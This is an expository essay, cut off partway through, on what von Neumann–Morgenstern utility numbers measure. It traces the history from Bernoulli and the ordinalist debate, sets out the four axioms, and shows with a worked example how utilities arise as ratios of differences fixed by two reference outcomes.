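# What a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function measures: utility as a ratio set by two reference outcomes

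## Utility numbers before 1944: rankings, differences and scales

A von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome for a person, so that ranking gambles by the probability-weighted average of these numbers matches the person's own ranking. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the idea in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists made it their main model of choice under risk, and philosophers adopted it as a standard of rational choice. Despite this wide use, it is not obvious what the numbers measure. The theory does not support the conclusion that a person wants an outcome with utility 0.8 twice as much as one with utility 0.4. The reason lies in how the numbers get their zero and unit, which economists had argued about for decades before 1944.

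An outcome is a complete description of what happens, as far as the agent (the person or other decision maker) cares about it. If Anna cares only about what she drinks, "tea" is an outcome. If she also cares who makes it, the description must include that too. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one, such as a coin toss between tea and milk. Anna prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea higher, and she is indifferent between them if she ranks them equally. Indifference is a definite judgment, so it differs from being unable to compare the two. Most theories also require preferences to be transitive: if Anna prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she prefers tea to milk. Fishburn (1968) explains in *Utility Theory* that if an agent can put a finite list of alternatives in a complete order, we can assign numbers that mirror that order.

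### What survives a change of numbers

Ordinal utility numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Assigning 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to milk fits these choices, but so does assigning 100, 0 and −8. Any other numbers in the same order would fit equally well.

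Length, by contrast, has a fixed zero, and only its unit is a matter of convention. A pencil 19 centimetres long is also 7.48 inches long, but an arm that is four times as long as the pencil in centimetres is four times as long in any other unit. Length is therefore measured on a ratio scale, where ratios between the values themselves stay the same whatever unit one picks.

Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit falls in between. To make a thermometer, someone marks two points on a glass tube, say 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divides up the distance between them. Both marks are conventions, so the ratio of two readings depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the morning is 10 °C and the afternoon is 20 °C, the afternoon is "twice as hot" in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 50 and 68, a ratio of only 1.36.

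Suppose the temperature then climbs from 20 °C to 40 °C. This rise of 20 degrees is twice the earlier rise of 10. In Fahrenheit the three readings are 50, 68 and 104, so the rises are 18 and 36 degrees, and the second is still twice the first.

The rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is to multiply by 1.8 and add 32. This is an instance of a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every value by the same positive number *a* and adds the same constant *b*:

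u′(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0.

Take any four outcomes x, y, z and w, where z and w have different values, and compare two differences after the change:

[u′(x) − u′(y)] / [u′(z) − u′(w)] = a[u(x) − u(y)] / a[u(z) − u(w)] = [u(x) − u(y)] / [u(z) − u(w)].

The subtraction removes *b* and the division removes *a*. An interval scale allows every positive affine transformation and no others, and it fixes the ratios of differences.

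On either an ordinal or an interval scale, we can assign Anna's utility the value 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. Milk can then have any negative value on an ordinal scale, but only one definite value on an interval scale. Anyone who claims that her utility has an interval scale must therefore explain why milk's value is, say, −1 and not −7.

The answer matters once chance is involved. Anna can choose either coffee for certain or a coin toss between tea and milk. With tea 3, coffee 2 and milk 1, the coin toss averages 2, the same as coffee. With tea 100, coffee 0 and milk −8, it averages 46, well above coffee's 0. Both numberings preserve her order of preference but give different results for the gamble. Two numberings related by a positive affine transformation always rank gambles the same way, because the transformation changes the average exactly as it changes each number. Ranking gambles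 by average utility therefore requires at least an interval scale, but not a ratio scale.

The psychologist Stanley Stevens set out this classification of scales in the 1940s, as Lenfant recounts in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, a review of the economist Ivan Moscati's history of the subject. Most of the people in the earlier debate didn't have it, which probably explains some of their difficulties.

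### Bernoulli: from the value of money to choices between gambles

Averaging over chances began with the pricing of bets. Seventeenth-century mathematicians held that the fair price of a gamble is its expected payoff. In an example from Christiaan Huygens, given in Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, a player picks one of two closed hands, one holding three shillings and the other seven. Huygens valued this chance at ½·3 + ½·7 = 5 shillings. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game for which the rule gives an implausible price. In a simpler version by Gabriel Cramer, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 1 coin if that takes one toss, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds ½ to the expected payoff (1 × ½, then 2 × ¼, then 4 × ⅛), so the total is infinite. Yet, as Cramer observed, no reasonable person would pay even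 20 coins to play.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his solution in 1738. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954) begins with a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought that the poor man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000 and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If these judgments are right, the ticket's worth depends on who holds it, so one should average the utility of the money instead of the money itself.

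He then hypothesized that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has. If *x* is the person's fortune, a tiny gain dx adds utility dy = b·dx/x, and summing these from a starting fortune *a* gives y = b·log(x/a). Under this rule, facing two equally likely final fortunes is as good as having their geometric mean for certain. Someone who has 1,000 ducats and the ticket is therefore as well off as someone with √(1,000 × 21,000), or about 4,583 ducats, so the ticket is worth about 3,583 ducats to him. It is worth about 9,950 to someone with a million ducats.

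Bernoulli applied the same rule to a merchant who ships goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. By his calculation, the policy still benefits the merchant if the rest of his fortune is below 5,043 rubles, and it benefits the insurer if the insurer's fortune is above 14,243. In the coin game, a player who owns 100 ducats should value the chance to play at about 4 ducats.

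Bernoulli took it as beyond doubt that 1,000 ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man, a claim that involves no gamble. In later vocabulary, he started from strength of preference (how much more someone wants one outcome than another when no chance is involved) and derived attitude to risk from it (how readily someone accepts a gamble in place of a sure thing). He had no separate way to measure strength of preference. Cramer had already proposed, in a letter of 1728, that the value of money grows with its square root, so that 40 million gives twice the satisfaction of 10 million. That curve puts the price of the coin game below 3 ducats. Both curves make the price finite, but Bernoulli and Cramer could defend them only by their plausibility and by how well the results agreed with what sensible people do.

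In Bernoulli's algebra, the constant *b*, which sets the unit of utility, cancels out when one calculates what a gamble is worth. The choice of the starting fortune as the zero cancels out too, so his rule used only ratios of utility differences. He simply assumed that utility was a quantity that had such differences.

### The ordinalist challenge

Bernoulli's theory entered economics in the 1870s, and according to Moscati most economists accepted it, with reservations, until the 1910s. In those years economists were rebuilding their subject around marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good. They hoped to measure utility on more than an interval scale. Moscati (2011) argues that William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras understood measurement as physicists then did, as finding how many times a magnitude contains a unit. He concludes that they were not cardinalists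 in today's sense, which is associated with ranking differences in utility. Lenfant questions how much of this history ideas about measurement can explain by themselves, and would put more weight on changing ideas of rationality.

The zero point of utility was questioned first. In the 1890s, Irving Fisher pointed out in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices* that adding up marginal utilities leaves an arbitrary constant in the total. He wrote that one could even claim that total disutility exceeds total utility and that people can only keep the disagreeable to a minimum.

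Vilfredo Pareto and the economists who followed him, the ordinalists, went much further by proposing to give up utility as a quantity and keep it as an index of rank. A shopper with a given income, facing given prices, buys the bundle she ranks highest among those she can afford. Any renumbering that keeps her ranking leads to the same purchase, so the sizes of the numbers don't help explain what she buys. Her choices show that she ranks tea above coffee, but the ordinalists found nothing that could show that tea has twice the utility.

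Part of their motive was a positivist view of science, on which a claim that no observation can test has no meaning. Few philosophers hold that view now, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that the challenge survives without it, and this seems right. Desires do not come with numbers attached, so if it is correct to give someone's desire the number 5, some non-numerical fact about the person must make it correct, and it is fair to ask which one. Until somebody could answer, expected utility was in serious trouble, because numbers that carry only order cannot rank gambles by their average, as Anna's coin toss showed. By the early 1940s the theory had few supporters left among economists.

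### Comparing differences

Pareto sometimes assumed that people can compare transitions as well as rank bundles of goods, so that someone could judge the change from A to B to be a greater improvement than the change from B to C. Lenfant describes this as an inconsistency, since the assumption is not needed for the theory of market equilibrium and a pure ordinalist cannot accept it. Moscati, in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, traces today's notion of cardinal utility to the discussion that Pareto started, and so to the period when economists were supposedly abandoning the idea. The discussion continued quietly through the 1920s and intensified between 1934 and 1938, and the last contributions came in 1944.

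Comparing two transitions narrows the range of utility numbers that fit a ranking, but does not settle them. Suppose Anna says that going from milk to coffee is a bigger improvement than going from coffee to tea. This rules out tea 100, coffee 0, milk −8, where the steps are 8 and 100. It still allows tea 3, coffee 2.5, milk 1, as well as tea 3, coffee 2.1, milk 1, and infinitely many others. Settling the numbers requires many outcomes, equal steps among them, and some guarantee that her comparisons of steps fit together the way differences between numbers do.

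The Austrian mathematician Franz Alt stated conditions of this kind in 1936. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (Hosoya 2021) explains his system. Its basic judgment is that the improvement from y to x is at least as great as the improvement from w to z. One axiom ties these judgments to ordinary preference. If x is at least as good as y, then the improvement from any z to x is at least as great as the improvement from z to y. Another axiom concerns successive improvements. If the improvement from a to b is at least as great as that from d to e, and the improvement from b to c is at least as great as that from e to f, then the improvement from a to c is at least as great as that from d to f. A further axiom, continuity, excludes jumps in the comparisons. If the outcomes also vary without gaps, as amounts of money roughly do, then there is a utility function whose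 differences rank the improvements correctly. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so comparisons of differences produce an interval scale without using gambles.

Hosoya's proof builds the numbers step by step, as an example with money shows. Winning nothing gets the value 0 and winning €100 gets the value 1. The agent then names the sum that improves on €100 exactly as much as €100 improves on nothing. If she names €250, that sum gets the value 2. Next she names the sum that splits the step from nothing to €100 into two equal improvements. If she names €40, that sum gets the value ½. Further halving gives quarters and eighths, and continuity determines the remaining values. Alt's axioms partly overlapped, and later writers reduced them to a shorter list. Alt wrote in German, and an English translation appeared only in 1971, which helps explain why his result had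 less influence than it might have had.

Others tried to measure utility from data. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch opened his 1932 study by asking whether marginal utility is measurable, and complained that an earlier generation had obscured the question with metaphysical and confused discussion. He applied one of his methods to American household budgets. His collaboration with Fisher produced little.

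The weak point of this approach was evidence. Oskar Lange, whose 1934 article set off the most heated years of the debate, separated the two abilities that Pareto had not distinguished. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, an essay by the economist Murray Rothbard, credits Lange with observing that acts of choice reveal only a ranking. It also reports that Lionel Robbins, a defender of ordinalism, later admitted he could tell that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Most people can probably make similar judgments about paintings they know. But if the sizes of the two gaps were reversed, Robbins would still make the same choice between any two of the paintings. Only his own report indicates the sizes, and a strict ordinalist does not count such reports as evidence. Paul Samuelson, who answered Lange, properly worked out when comparisons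 of transitions yield a cardinal utility, but he doubted that people make such comparisons in the required way.

The mathematics of utility differences was largely in place by 1944, but the theory still lacked an observable behavior that would depend on which of two differences was larger. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, had seen in 1926 that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking. Von Neumann rediscovered this idea and, with Morgenstern, gave it a simpler form in which an agent's choices between gambles show which difference is larger.

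## How two reference outcomes produce a utility number, 1944–1947

Alt's construction required people to compare one improvement with another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked them only to compare lotteries, and the ordinalists had never denied that people have preferences between the options they are offered. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, illustrates the difference with the sum of money whose utility lies halfway between the utility of nothing and that of $100. In Alt's system, a person names the sum for which going from nothing to that sum is as big an improvement as going from that sum to $100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern look for the sum that a person finds as good as a coin toss between nothing and $100. Economists later argued about whether the two sums have to be the same, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's mathematics requires only the one found by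 the coin toss.

Suppose Anna's evening can turn out in four ways, which she ranks from best to worst: she eats cake, eats ice cream, goes hungry, or gets food poisoning. We pick two of these as reference outcomes, say going hungry and cake, and give the worse one the value 0 and the better one the value 1. We then offer Anna a choice between ice cream for certain and a gamble that gives her cake with probability p and otherwise leaves her hungry. At p = 0.99 she takes the gamble, and at p = 0.3 she takes the ice cream. If she finds the two equally good at p = 0.8, then 0.8 is her indifference probability for ice cream, and we also use it as the utility of ice cream.

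So far the number 0.8 only records one answer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if Anna's preferences meet a few conditions, we can use the same number to work out her choice in any lottery where ice cream is a possible result.

### The four axioms

Let P, Q and R be lotteries, counting an outcome that is sure to happen as a lottery too. P ≻ Q means that Anna prefers P to Q, and P ~ Q means that she is indifferent between them. The expression (λ: P, 1−λ: R) stands for a lottery that gives P with probability λ and R otherwise.

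Completeness requires Anna to have a view about every pair of lotteries:

For any P and Q, exactly one of P ≻ Q, Q ≻ P and P ~ Q is true.

The construction needs this because it consists of questions put to Anna, and each question must have an answer. The requirement is strong because it covers lotteries that nobody would ever offer her. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, call the assumption that all lotteries are available "sometimes as heroic" as a similar assumption in a later theory. They also point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern were writing about games. A player who can roll a die can build any lottery over her own strategies, though not over the consequences.

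Transitivity requires her answers to fit together:

If P ≻ Q and Q ≻ R, then P ≻ R. If P ~ Q and Q ~ R, then P ~ R.

We need transitivity to chain comparisons, for instance to conclude that two lotteries are equally good because each is as good as a third. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Maurice, whose preferences violate it. He would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, so no three numbers can represent them.

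One could defend Maurice by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, because only turning down the mountains is cowardly. If he cares about that difference, the defence is fair, since an outcome has to describe everything the agent cares about. But someone who splits outcomes whenever preferences form a cycle can make any choices look transitive, and then the transitivity axiom rules out nothing.

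Continuity concerns a lottery that lies between two others:

If P ≻ Q and Q ≻ R, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that (α: P, 1−α: R) ≻ Q and Q ≻ (β: P, 1−β: R).

For Anna, this means that she prefers a gamble between cake and hunger to ice cream if the risk of hunger is small enough, and prefers ice cream if the chance of cake is small enough. Fishburn regards continuity as more of a concession to the real number system than a principle of rationality, although he finds some common sense in it. Someone who won't accept any risk of food poisoning, however small, to get cake instead of ice cream breaks the axiom, so the method can't be used to give her a utility number.

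Independence concerns what happens when we mix two lotteries with the same third lottery. For any λ strictly between 0 and 1:

If P ≻ Q, then (λ: P, 1−λ: R) ≻ (λ: Q, 1−λ: R). If P ~ Q, then (λ: P, 1−λ: R) ~ (λ: Q, 1−λ: R).

The usual defence of independence, which Fishburn gives, treats the mixtures as lotteries with two stages. Whichever mixture Anna chooses, the first stage gives R with probability 1−λ. If R comes up, her choice makes no difference. Otherwise she faces P or Q, depending on which mixture she chose, so her preference between the mixtures should depend only on her preference between P and Q. Schmeidler and Wakker consider independence the most important innovation among the axioms, and most of the construction depends on it. They also note that people in experiments violate most of the axioms, so the theorem describes a consistent agent and not necessarily a typical one.

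*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth condition, reduction, which requires indifference between any two lotteries that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, however many stages they have. Fishburn doesn't need to state it, and neither do Schmeidler and Wakker, because they all define a lottery as an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, so a two-stage gamble is the same object as its one-stage equivalent. Both treatments require that Anna not care about the suspense of a second draw, unless we include the suspense in the outcomes.

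Readers of the 1944 edition had more trouble with the axioms than this list suggests. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave no proof there. They promised to publish one in a journal, but put it in an appendix to the second edition of 1947 instead. Fishburn calls their way of stating the axioms "terse and somewhat enigmatic". He points in particular to how they grouped equally good lotteries into classes and stated the axioms for these classes, without explaining this until 1947. Mixing classes makes sense only if swapping a prize for an equally good one never changes how good a lottery is. They had therefore implicitly assumed the half of independence that deals with indifference before stating any axiom.

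Later writers found that one can assume less. Fishburn, using axioms that Jensen published in 1967, assumes only the half of independence that deals with strict preference and proves the other half. Take the case where P ~ Q and both are better than R, and suppose for contradiction that the mixture of Q and R is better than the mixture of P and R in the same proportions. Then we can replace some of the Q with R until the two mixtures are equally good. But the diluted Q is worse than P, so by the strict half of independence its mixture must be worse than P's, which is a contradiction. In 1953, Israel Herstein and John Milnor had instead assumed only the indifference half, and only for fifty-fifty mixtures, and made up for it with a stronger form of continuity.

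### Why there is exactly one indifference probability

Before we can call 0.8 *the* utility of ice cream, we have to show that Anna has exactly one indifference probability.

Anna prefers cake to hunger. One gamble gives her cake with probability 0.9 and hunger otherwise, and another gives her cake with probability 0.8 and hunger otherwise. We can arrange the gambles so that both give cake with probability 0.8 and both give hunger with probability 0.1. They then differ only in the remaining 0.1, where the first gives cake and the second gives hunger. Since Anna prefers cake, independence implies that she prefers the first gamble. The same argument works for any two probabilities, so a gamble with a higher chance of the better reference outcome is always better.

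By continuity, the gamble is worse than ice cream for some values of p between 0 and 1 and better for others. Since a higher p makes a better gamble, all the values that make it worse than ice cream lie below all those that make it better, and there is a boundary between the two groups. At the boundary, the gamble can't be better than ice cream. If it were, then by continuity we could mix in a little more hunger and it would still be better, so the boundary would be lower. Nor can it be worse, since we could then mix in a little more cake and it would still be worse, so the boundary would be higher. By completeness, Anna is therefore indifferent between this gamble and ice cream. Any other value of p gives a gamble that is strictly better or strictly worse than this one, so by transitivity she is indifferent at only one value.

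The questioning also works only if Anna believes the probabilities we state, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes explicit. If she suspects that our 0.8 gamble gives cake only six times in ten, her indifference means that ice cream is worth a 0.6 chance of cake to her.

### Outcomes above and below the reference pair

Write b for the worse reference outcome and t for the better one, so that u(b) = 0 and u(t) = 1. For an outcome x between them, u(x) is the indifference probability p:

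x ~ (p: t, 1−p: b), so u(x) = p.

If x is better than t, then every gamble between b and t is worse than x, and asking about such gambles gets us nowhere. We can put t in the middle instead, and look for the probability q at which t for certain is as good as a gamble between x and b:

t ~ (q: x, 1−q: b).

If Anna is indifferent between t and a gamble that gives a better outcome x with probability q and b otherwise, the two have equal expected utility. Then 1 = q·u(x) + (1−q)·0, so u(x) = 1/q. The utility of x is 2 if q is 1/2, and 10 if q is 1/10.

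If x is worse than b, then b goes in the middle:

b ~ (q: t, 1−q: x).

Now 0 = q·1 + (1−q)·u(x), so u(x) = −q/(1−q).

In our example, food poisoning is such an outcome. Suppose Anna finds going hungry exactly as good as a gamble that gives her cake with probability 0.9 and food poisoning with probability 0.1. Then the utility of food poisoning is −0.9/0.1 = −9. The minus sign means only that she ranks food poisoning below going hungry, which we set to zero. When q, the probability of cake, is close to 1, a small change in q changes the utility a lot. If she had answered 0.95, the utility would have been −19, and at 0.99 it would have been −99.

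Both formulas assume that Anna evaluates gambles by their expected utility, but the ordinalists objected that expected utility made no sense without a prior measure of utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that we are using the expected utility principle in reverse. We start from what Anna would choose and work out which utilities would make sense of those choices, rather than starting from her utilities and working out what she should choose. Whenever we measure something we can't observe directly, we have to assume some connection between it and things we can observe, as we do when we infer temperature from the height of a column of mercury. If no utilities fit Anna's choices, the assumption was wrong in her case.

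That seems a fair reply. Her answers about ice cream and food poisoning will always yield two numbers, but we still have to prove that those numbers also fit all the choices we haven't asked her about.

### From single answers to all lotteries

A lottery can have several prizes, all of them between b and t. For example, L gives ice cream with probability 0.5, cake with probability 0.3 and hunger with probability 0.2. Anna finds ice cream exactly as good as a gamble that gives cake with probability 0.8 and hunger otherwise. By the indifference half of independence, we can replace ice cream with that gamble without making L better or worse. The only final results are then cake and hunger. Cake comes up directly with probability 0.3 and through the substituted gamble with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so L is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of cake, with hunger otherwise.

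The general case is no harder. Let a lottery give the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. We replace each outcome xᵢ in turn with the gamble (u(xᵢ): t, 1−u(xᵢ): b), and by transitivity the result after n replacements is as good as the original. Adding up all the ways of getting t gives

(p₁: x₁, …, pₙ: xₙ) ~ (s: t, 1−s: b), where s = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The number s is both the lottery's expected utility and the chance of t that Anna finds exactly as good as the lottery. We already know that she prefers a higher chance of t, so she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. For example, she prefers the sure ice cream, with a utility of 0.8, to L, with an expected utility of 0.7.

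This argument doesn't yet cover food poisoning, which is worse than any lottery between hunger and cake. But the proof can use other reference outcomes. To compare any two lotteries, we temporarily take the worst and best outcomes involved (or b and t, if these lie further out) as reference outcomes, so that everything falls between them. We then run the same argument and convert the numbers back to the original scale.

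With food poisoning at 0 and cake at 1, Anna's answer about hunger gives it a temporary value of 0.9. Ice cream is as good as an 0.8 chance of cake and a 0.2 chance of hunger. Replacing hunger with its own gamble turns this into a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 chance of cake, with food poisoning as the alternative. To return to the original scale, we shift and stretch these values so that hunger is at 0 and cake is still at 1. Ice cream becomes (0.98 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8, and food poisoning becomes (0 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = −9, as before. This derivation doesn't assume that Anna maximizes expected utility. Fishburn's proof handles the general case in the same way. He keeps one ordered pair fixed, considers every range of lotteries that includes the pair, and shows that any two scales that agree on the pair agree wherever they overlap. The proof therefore doesn't need a best or a worst outcome overall.

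We can now predict Anna's answer to a question we never asked her. She should find ice cream for certain exactly as good as cake with a 2% risk of food poisoning. If she chooses the ice cream when the risk is only 1%, either one of her earlier answers was inaccurate or her preferences break an axiom. Her first two answers couldn't conflict in this way because each set the value of a different outcome, so we can test the theory only from the third answer on.

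The theorem also holds in the other direction: anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies all four axioms. Expected values are numbers, so any two can be compared and the ranking is never circular. They change smoothly with the probabilities, which gives continuity. Mixing in R adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison, which gives independence. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formalized the proof that the axioms are necessary and sufficient in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, so that a computer can check each step.

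### How much freedom remains

Suppose the expected value of another function, u′, also ranks all of Anna's lotteries correctly. How different can u′ be from u?

For an outcome x between b and t, Anna is indifferent between x and a gamble with probability u(x) of getting t. The expected value of u′ must be equal on both sides, so

u′(x) = u(x)·u′(t) + [1 − u(x)]·u′(b) = u′(b) + u(x)·[u′(t) − u′(b)].

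For x above t, we start from t ~ (q: x, 1−q: b) and get u′(t) = q·u′(x) + (1−q)·u′(b). Rearranging gives u′(x) − u′(b) = (1/q)·[u′(t) − u′(b)], and since 1/q is u(x), this is the same equation. For x below b, the indifference b ~ (q: t, 1−q: x) leads to it again, with −q/(1−q) as u(x). If we write a for u′(t) − u′(b) and c for u′(b), then in every case

u′(x) = a·u(x) + c.

Anna prefers t to b, so a is positive and the new function is a positive affine transformation of the old one. Every such transformation of u ranks lotteries in the same order as u, so preferences between lotteries alone give an interval scale.

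We can also solve the equation for u(x):

u(x) = [u′(x) − u′(b)] / [u′(t) − u′(b)].

The right-hand side has the same value for every function whose average ranks lotteries as Anna does, whatever its zero and unit. Ice cream has a utility of 0.8 on our scale because the difference in utility between ice cream and hunger is 0.8 times the difference between cake and hunger. For an outcome ranked between the two reference outcomes, this ratio equals the indifference probability.

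The uniqueness holds only if we require a lottery's score to be the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. Suppose we instead score every lottery by the cube of its expected utility. A higher expected utility always has a higher cube, so these scores also put all of Anna's lotteries in the correct order. Ice cream scores 0.512, and so does the gamble with a 0.8 chance of cake. But averaging the scores of the gamble's prizes would give 0.8, not 0.512. The averaging requirement therefore excludes the cubes, but preferences between lotteries don't impose that requirement by themselves.

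Fishburn mentions a parallel from choices without risk. Under suitable conditions, one can represent preferences between bundles of goods by scoring each good and adding the scores. The total is also unique up to a positive affine transformation, here because the scores are added. In both theories, the interval scale results from representing a ranking in a convenient numerical form.

### Changing the reference outcomes

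Anyone who dislikes our choice of hunger and cake can pick another pair. Let b* be the new zero and t* the new unit, with t* preferred to b*. The ratio of differences tells us how to convert:

u*(x) = [u(x) − u(b*)] / [u(t*) − u(b*)].

If we keep hunger at 0 but use ice cream as the unit, we divide every utility by 0.8. Cake goes from 1 to 1.25, and food poisoning goes from −9 to −11.25. We can check the figure for cake against Anna's original answer. Cake is now above the better reference outcome, so its utility is 1/q, where q is the probability of cake that makes a gamble between cake and hunger as good as ice cream. Anna has already told us that q is 0.8, which gives 1.25. The figure for food poisoning lets us predict her answer to a question we haven't asked. Going hungry should be as good to her as a gamble with about a 0.918 chance of ice cream, and food poisoning otherwise.

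This change left the zero where it was, so every number grew by the same factor. If we move the zero as well, the picture looks rather different:

| Outcome | Hunger 0, cake 1 | Hunger 0, ice cream 1 | Food poisoning 0, cake 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Ice cream | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Going hungry | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Food poisoning | −9 | −11.25 | 0 |

All three columns describe the same preferences. Cake has 1.25 times the utility of ice cream in the first two but only about 1.02 times in the last, so neither figure is the true ratio between cake and ice cream. In every column, the step from ice cream up to cake is a quarter of the step from hunger up to ice cream. The steps are 0.2 and 0.8 in the first column, 0.25 and 1 in the second, and 0.02 and 0.08 in the last. This comparison still doesn't settle how strongly Anna wants the cake, since we have learned about the steps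 only from her gambles.

The rule also shows why the two reference outcomes can't be equally good. If Anna were indifferent between b* and t*, we would be dividing by zero. She would also be indifferent between all gambles on them, so we would learn nothing by varying the probability. The method can't be used for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes, because she has no usable pair. She still has a utility function, but it gives every outcome the same number.

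It also matters which of the two reference outcomes is better. Anna's opposite, Otto, prefers food poisoning to hunger, hunger to ice cream and ice cream to cake, and he reverses all her preferences between lotteries too. He is indifferent whenever Anna is, so he also finds ice cream exactly as good as a 0.8 chance of cake and a 0.2 chance of hunger. If we set hunger to 0 and cake to 1 for both of them, their indifferences give the same four numbers, although she wants the expected value to be high and he wants it to be low.

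Multiplying every utility by −1 changes the sign of both differences in a ratio, so the ratio stays the same. Ratios of differences therefore determine an agent's indifferences but not which outcomes are better. To settle that, we need to know one strict preference, which we use when we assign 1 to the reference outcome the agent prefers. Otto prefers hunger to cake, so we would have to set cake to 0 and hunger to 1. Ice cream would then have utility 0.2 and food poisoning 10.

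### Utility as a function of three outcomes

If the utility of cake depends on which two outcomes we measure it against, we could put those outcomes into the notation. A participant in an online forum discussion has proposed this, suggesting that a function of three outcomes is the most natural way to represent utility. The function answers the question of how many times better x is than y, when we measure both from z:

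B(x, y; z) = [u(x) − u(z)] / [u(y) − u(z)].

For Anna, B(cake, ice cream; hunger) is 1.25, and B(cake, ice cream; food poisoning) is about 1.02. These values are ratios of differences, so unlike the numbers in the table, they don't depend on the choice of zero and unit. Each corresponds to a single indifference between a sure outcome and a gamble. The notation makes it hard to say that cake is 1.25 times as good as ice cream without adding "compared with going hungry".

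The value of B depends on the order of the three outcomes, but once we know it for one of the six possible orders, we can calculate the other five. If B(x, y; z) is r, then B(y, x; z) is 1/r and B(x, z; y) is 1 − r. With r = 1.25, B(y, x; z) is 0.8, the utility of ice cream on our original scale. B(x, z; y) is −0.25, which means that cake is a quarter as far from ice cream as hunger is, and in the opposite direction.

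We can recover a VNM utility function from B by choosing two outcomes y and z, with y the better one, and setting u(x) = B(x, y; z). We need to know separately which of the two is better, because B is the same for Anna and Otto. This point appears in a reply in the same discussion, as a request for a sign to go with the indifferences.

The same reply raised a problem that appears when we know only some of the values. Suppose that Anna also enters a raffle in which she can win a bicycle, a lamp or a mug, which she ranks in that order, and that B(bicycle, lamp; mug) = 10. Together with B(cake, ice cream; hunger) = 1.25, this gives us one value for each of two separate triples. On our original scale hunger is 0, ice cream 0.8 and cake 1. For the raffle prizes, all we can say is that

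u(mug) = m, u(lamp) = m + d and u(bicycle) = m + 10d,

where m can be any number and d any positive number. Changing m moves the three prizes up or down together, and changing d stretches or shrinks the distances between them. Neither change affects B within either triple.

What Anna should choose depends on both unknowns. She prefers a lamp to a cake if m + d is greater than 1. Now suppose she must choose between a coin toss for cake or a mug and a coin toss for ice cream or a lamp. The expected utilities are (1 + m)/2 and (0.8 + m + d)/2. Here m cancels out, so she should prefer the first toss if d is below 0.2 and the second if d is above 0.2. We can't determine which is the case from what we know about the two triples.

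Two more answers from Anna would connect them. If she finds the mug as good as a 0.5 chance of cake and otherwise hunger, then m is 0.5. If she finds the lamp as good as a 0.6 chance of cake and otherwise hunger, then d is 0.1, the bicycle has utility 1.5, and she should take the toss with the cake.

It follows from the uniqueness proof that we can freely choose two of the utilities for n outcomes, so we need n − 2 answers from Anna to settle the rest. Six outcomes need four answers, and the two triples supplied only two. If both triples had included hunger, there would be five outcomes and one missing answer, because their scales would share a zero but not a unit. Triples that share two outcomes, one better than the other, need no further answer, which is why we could put ice cream and food poisoning on the same scale straight away after comparing each with hunger and cake. If we ask every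 question against the same reference pair, n − 2 answers always give a common scale, but the same number of answers about scattered triples may leave some outcomes unconnected.

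## The dispute over what the number means, 1947–1957

Anna's answers about gambles make the step from hunger to ice cream four times as large as the step from ice cream to cake. The ordinalists had denied that anyone could observe the sizes of such steps, but a few ordinary choices now seemed to reveal them. Over the next ten years, most economists in the debate came to doubt that these were the steps the older argument had been about.

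### Two readings in the original text

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own text supports both sides. They grant at the start that a numerical utility depends on comparing differences, which requires more of people than ranking does. They then propose to infer the comparison from a choice. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out whether her preference for coffee over milk is larger than her preference for tea over coffee, we offer her either coffee or a fifty-fifty chance of tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, von Neumann and Morgenstern see a "plausible base" for the estimate that her preference for coffee over milk is larger.

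Using other probabilities, they suggest the indifference probability as an estimate of the ratio between two preferences. If one unit of some good for certain is exactly as desirable as a 0.6 chance of two units and otherwise nothing, they take the utility of one unit to be 0.6 times the utility of two. (This puts the zero at having nothing, though they don't mention it there.)

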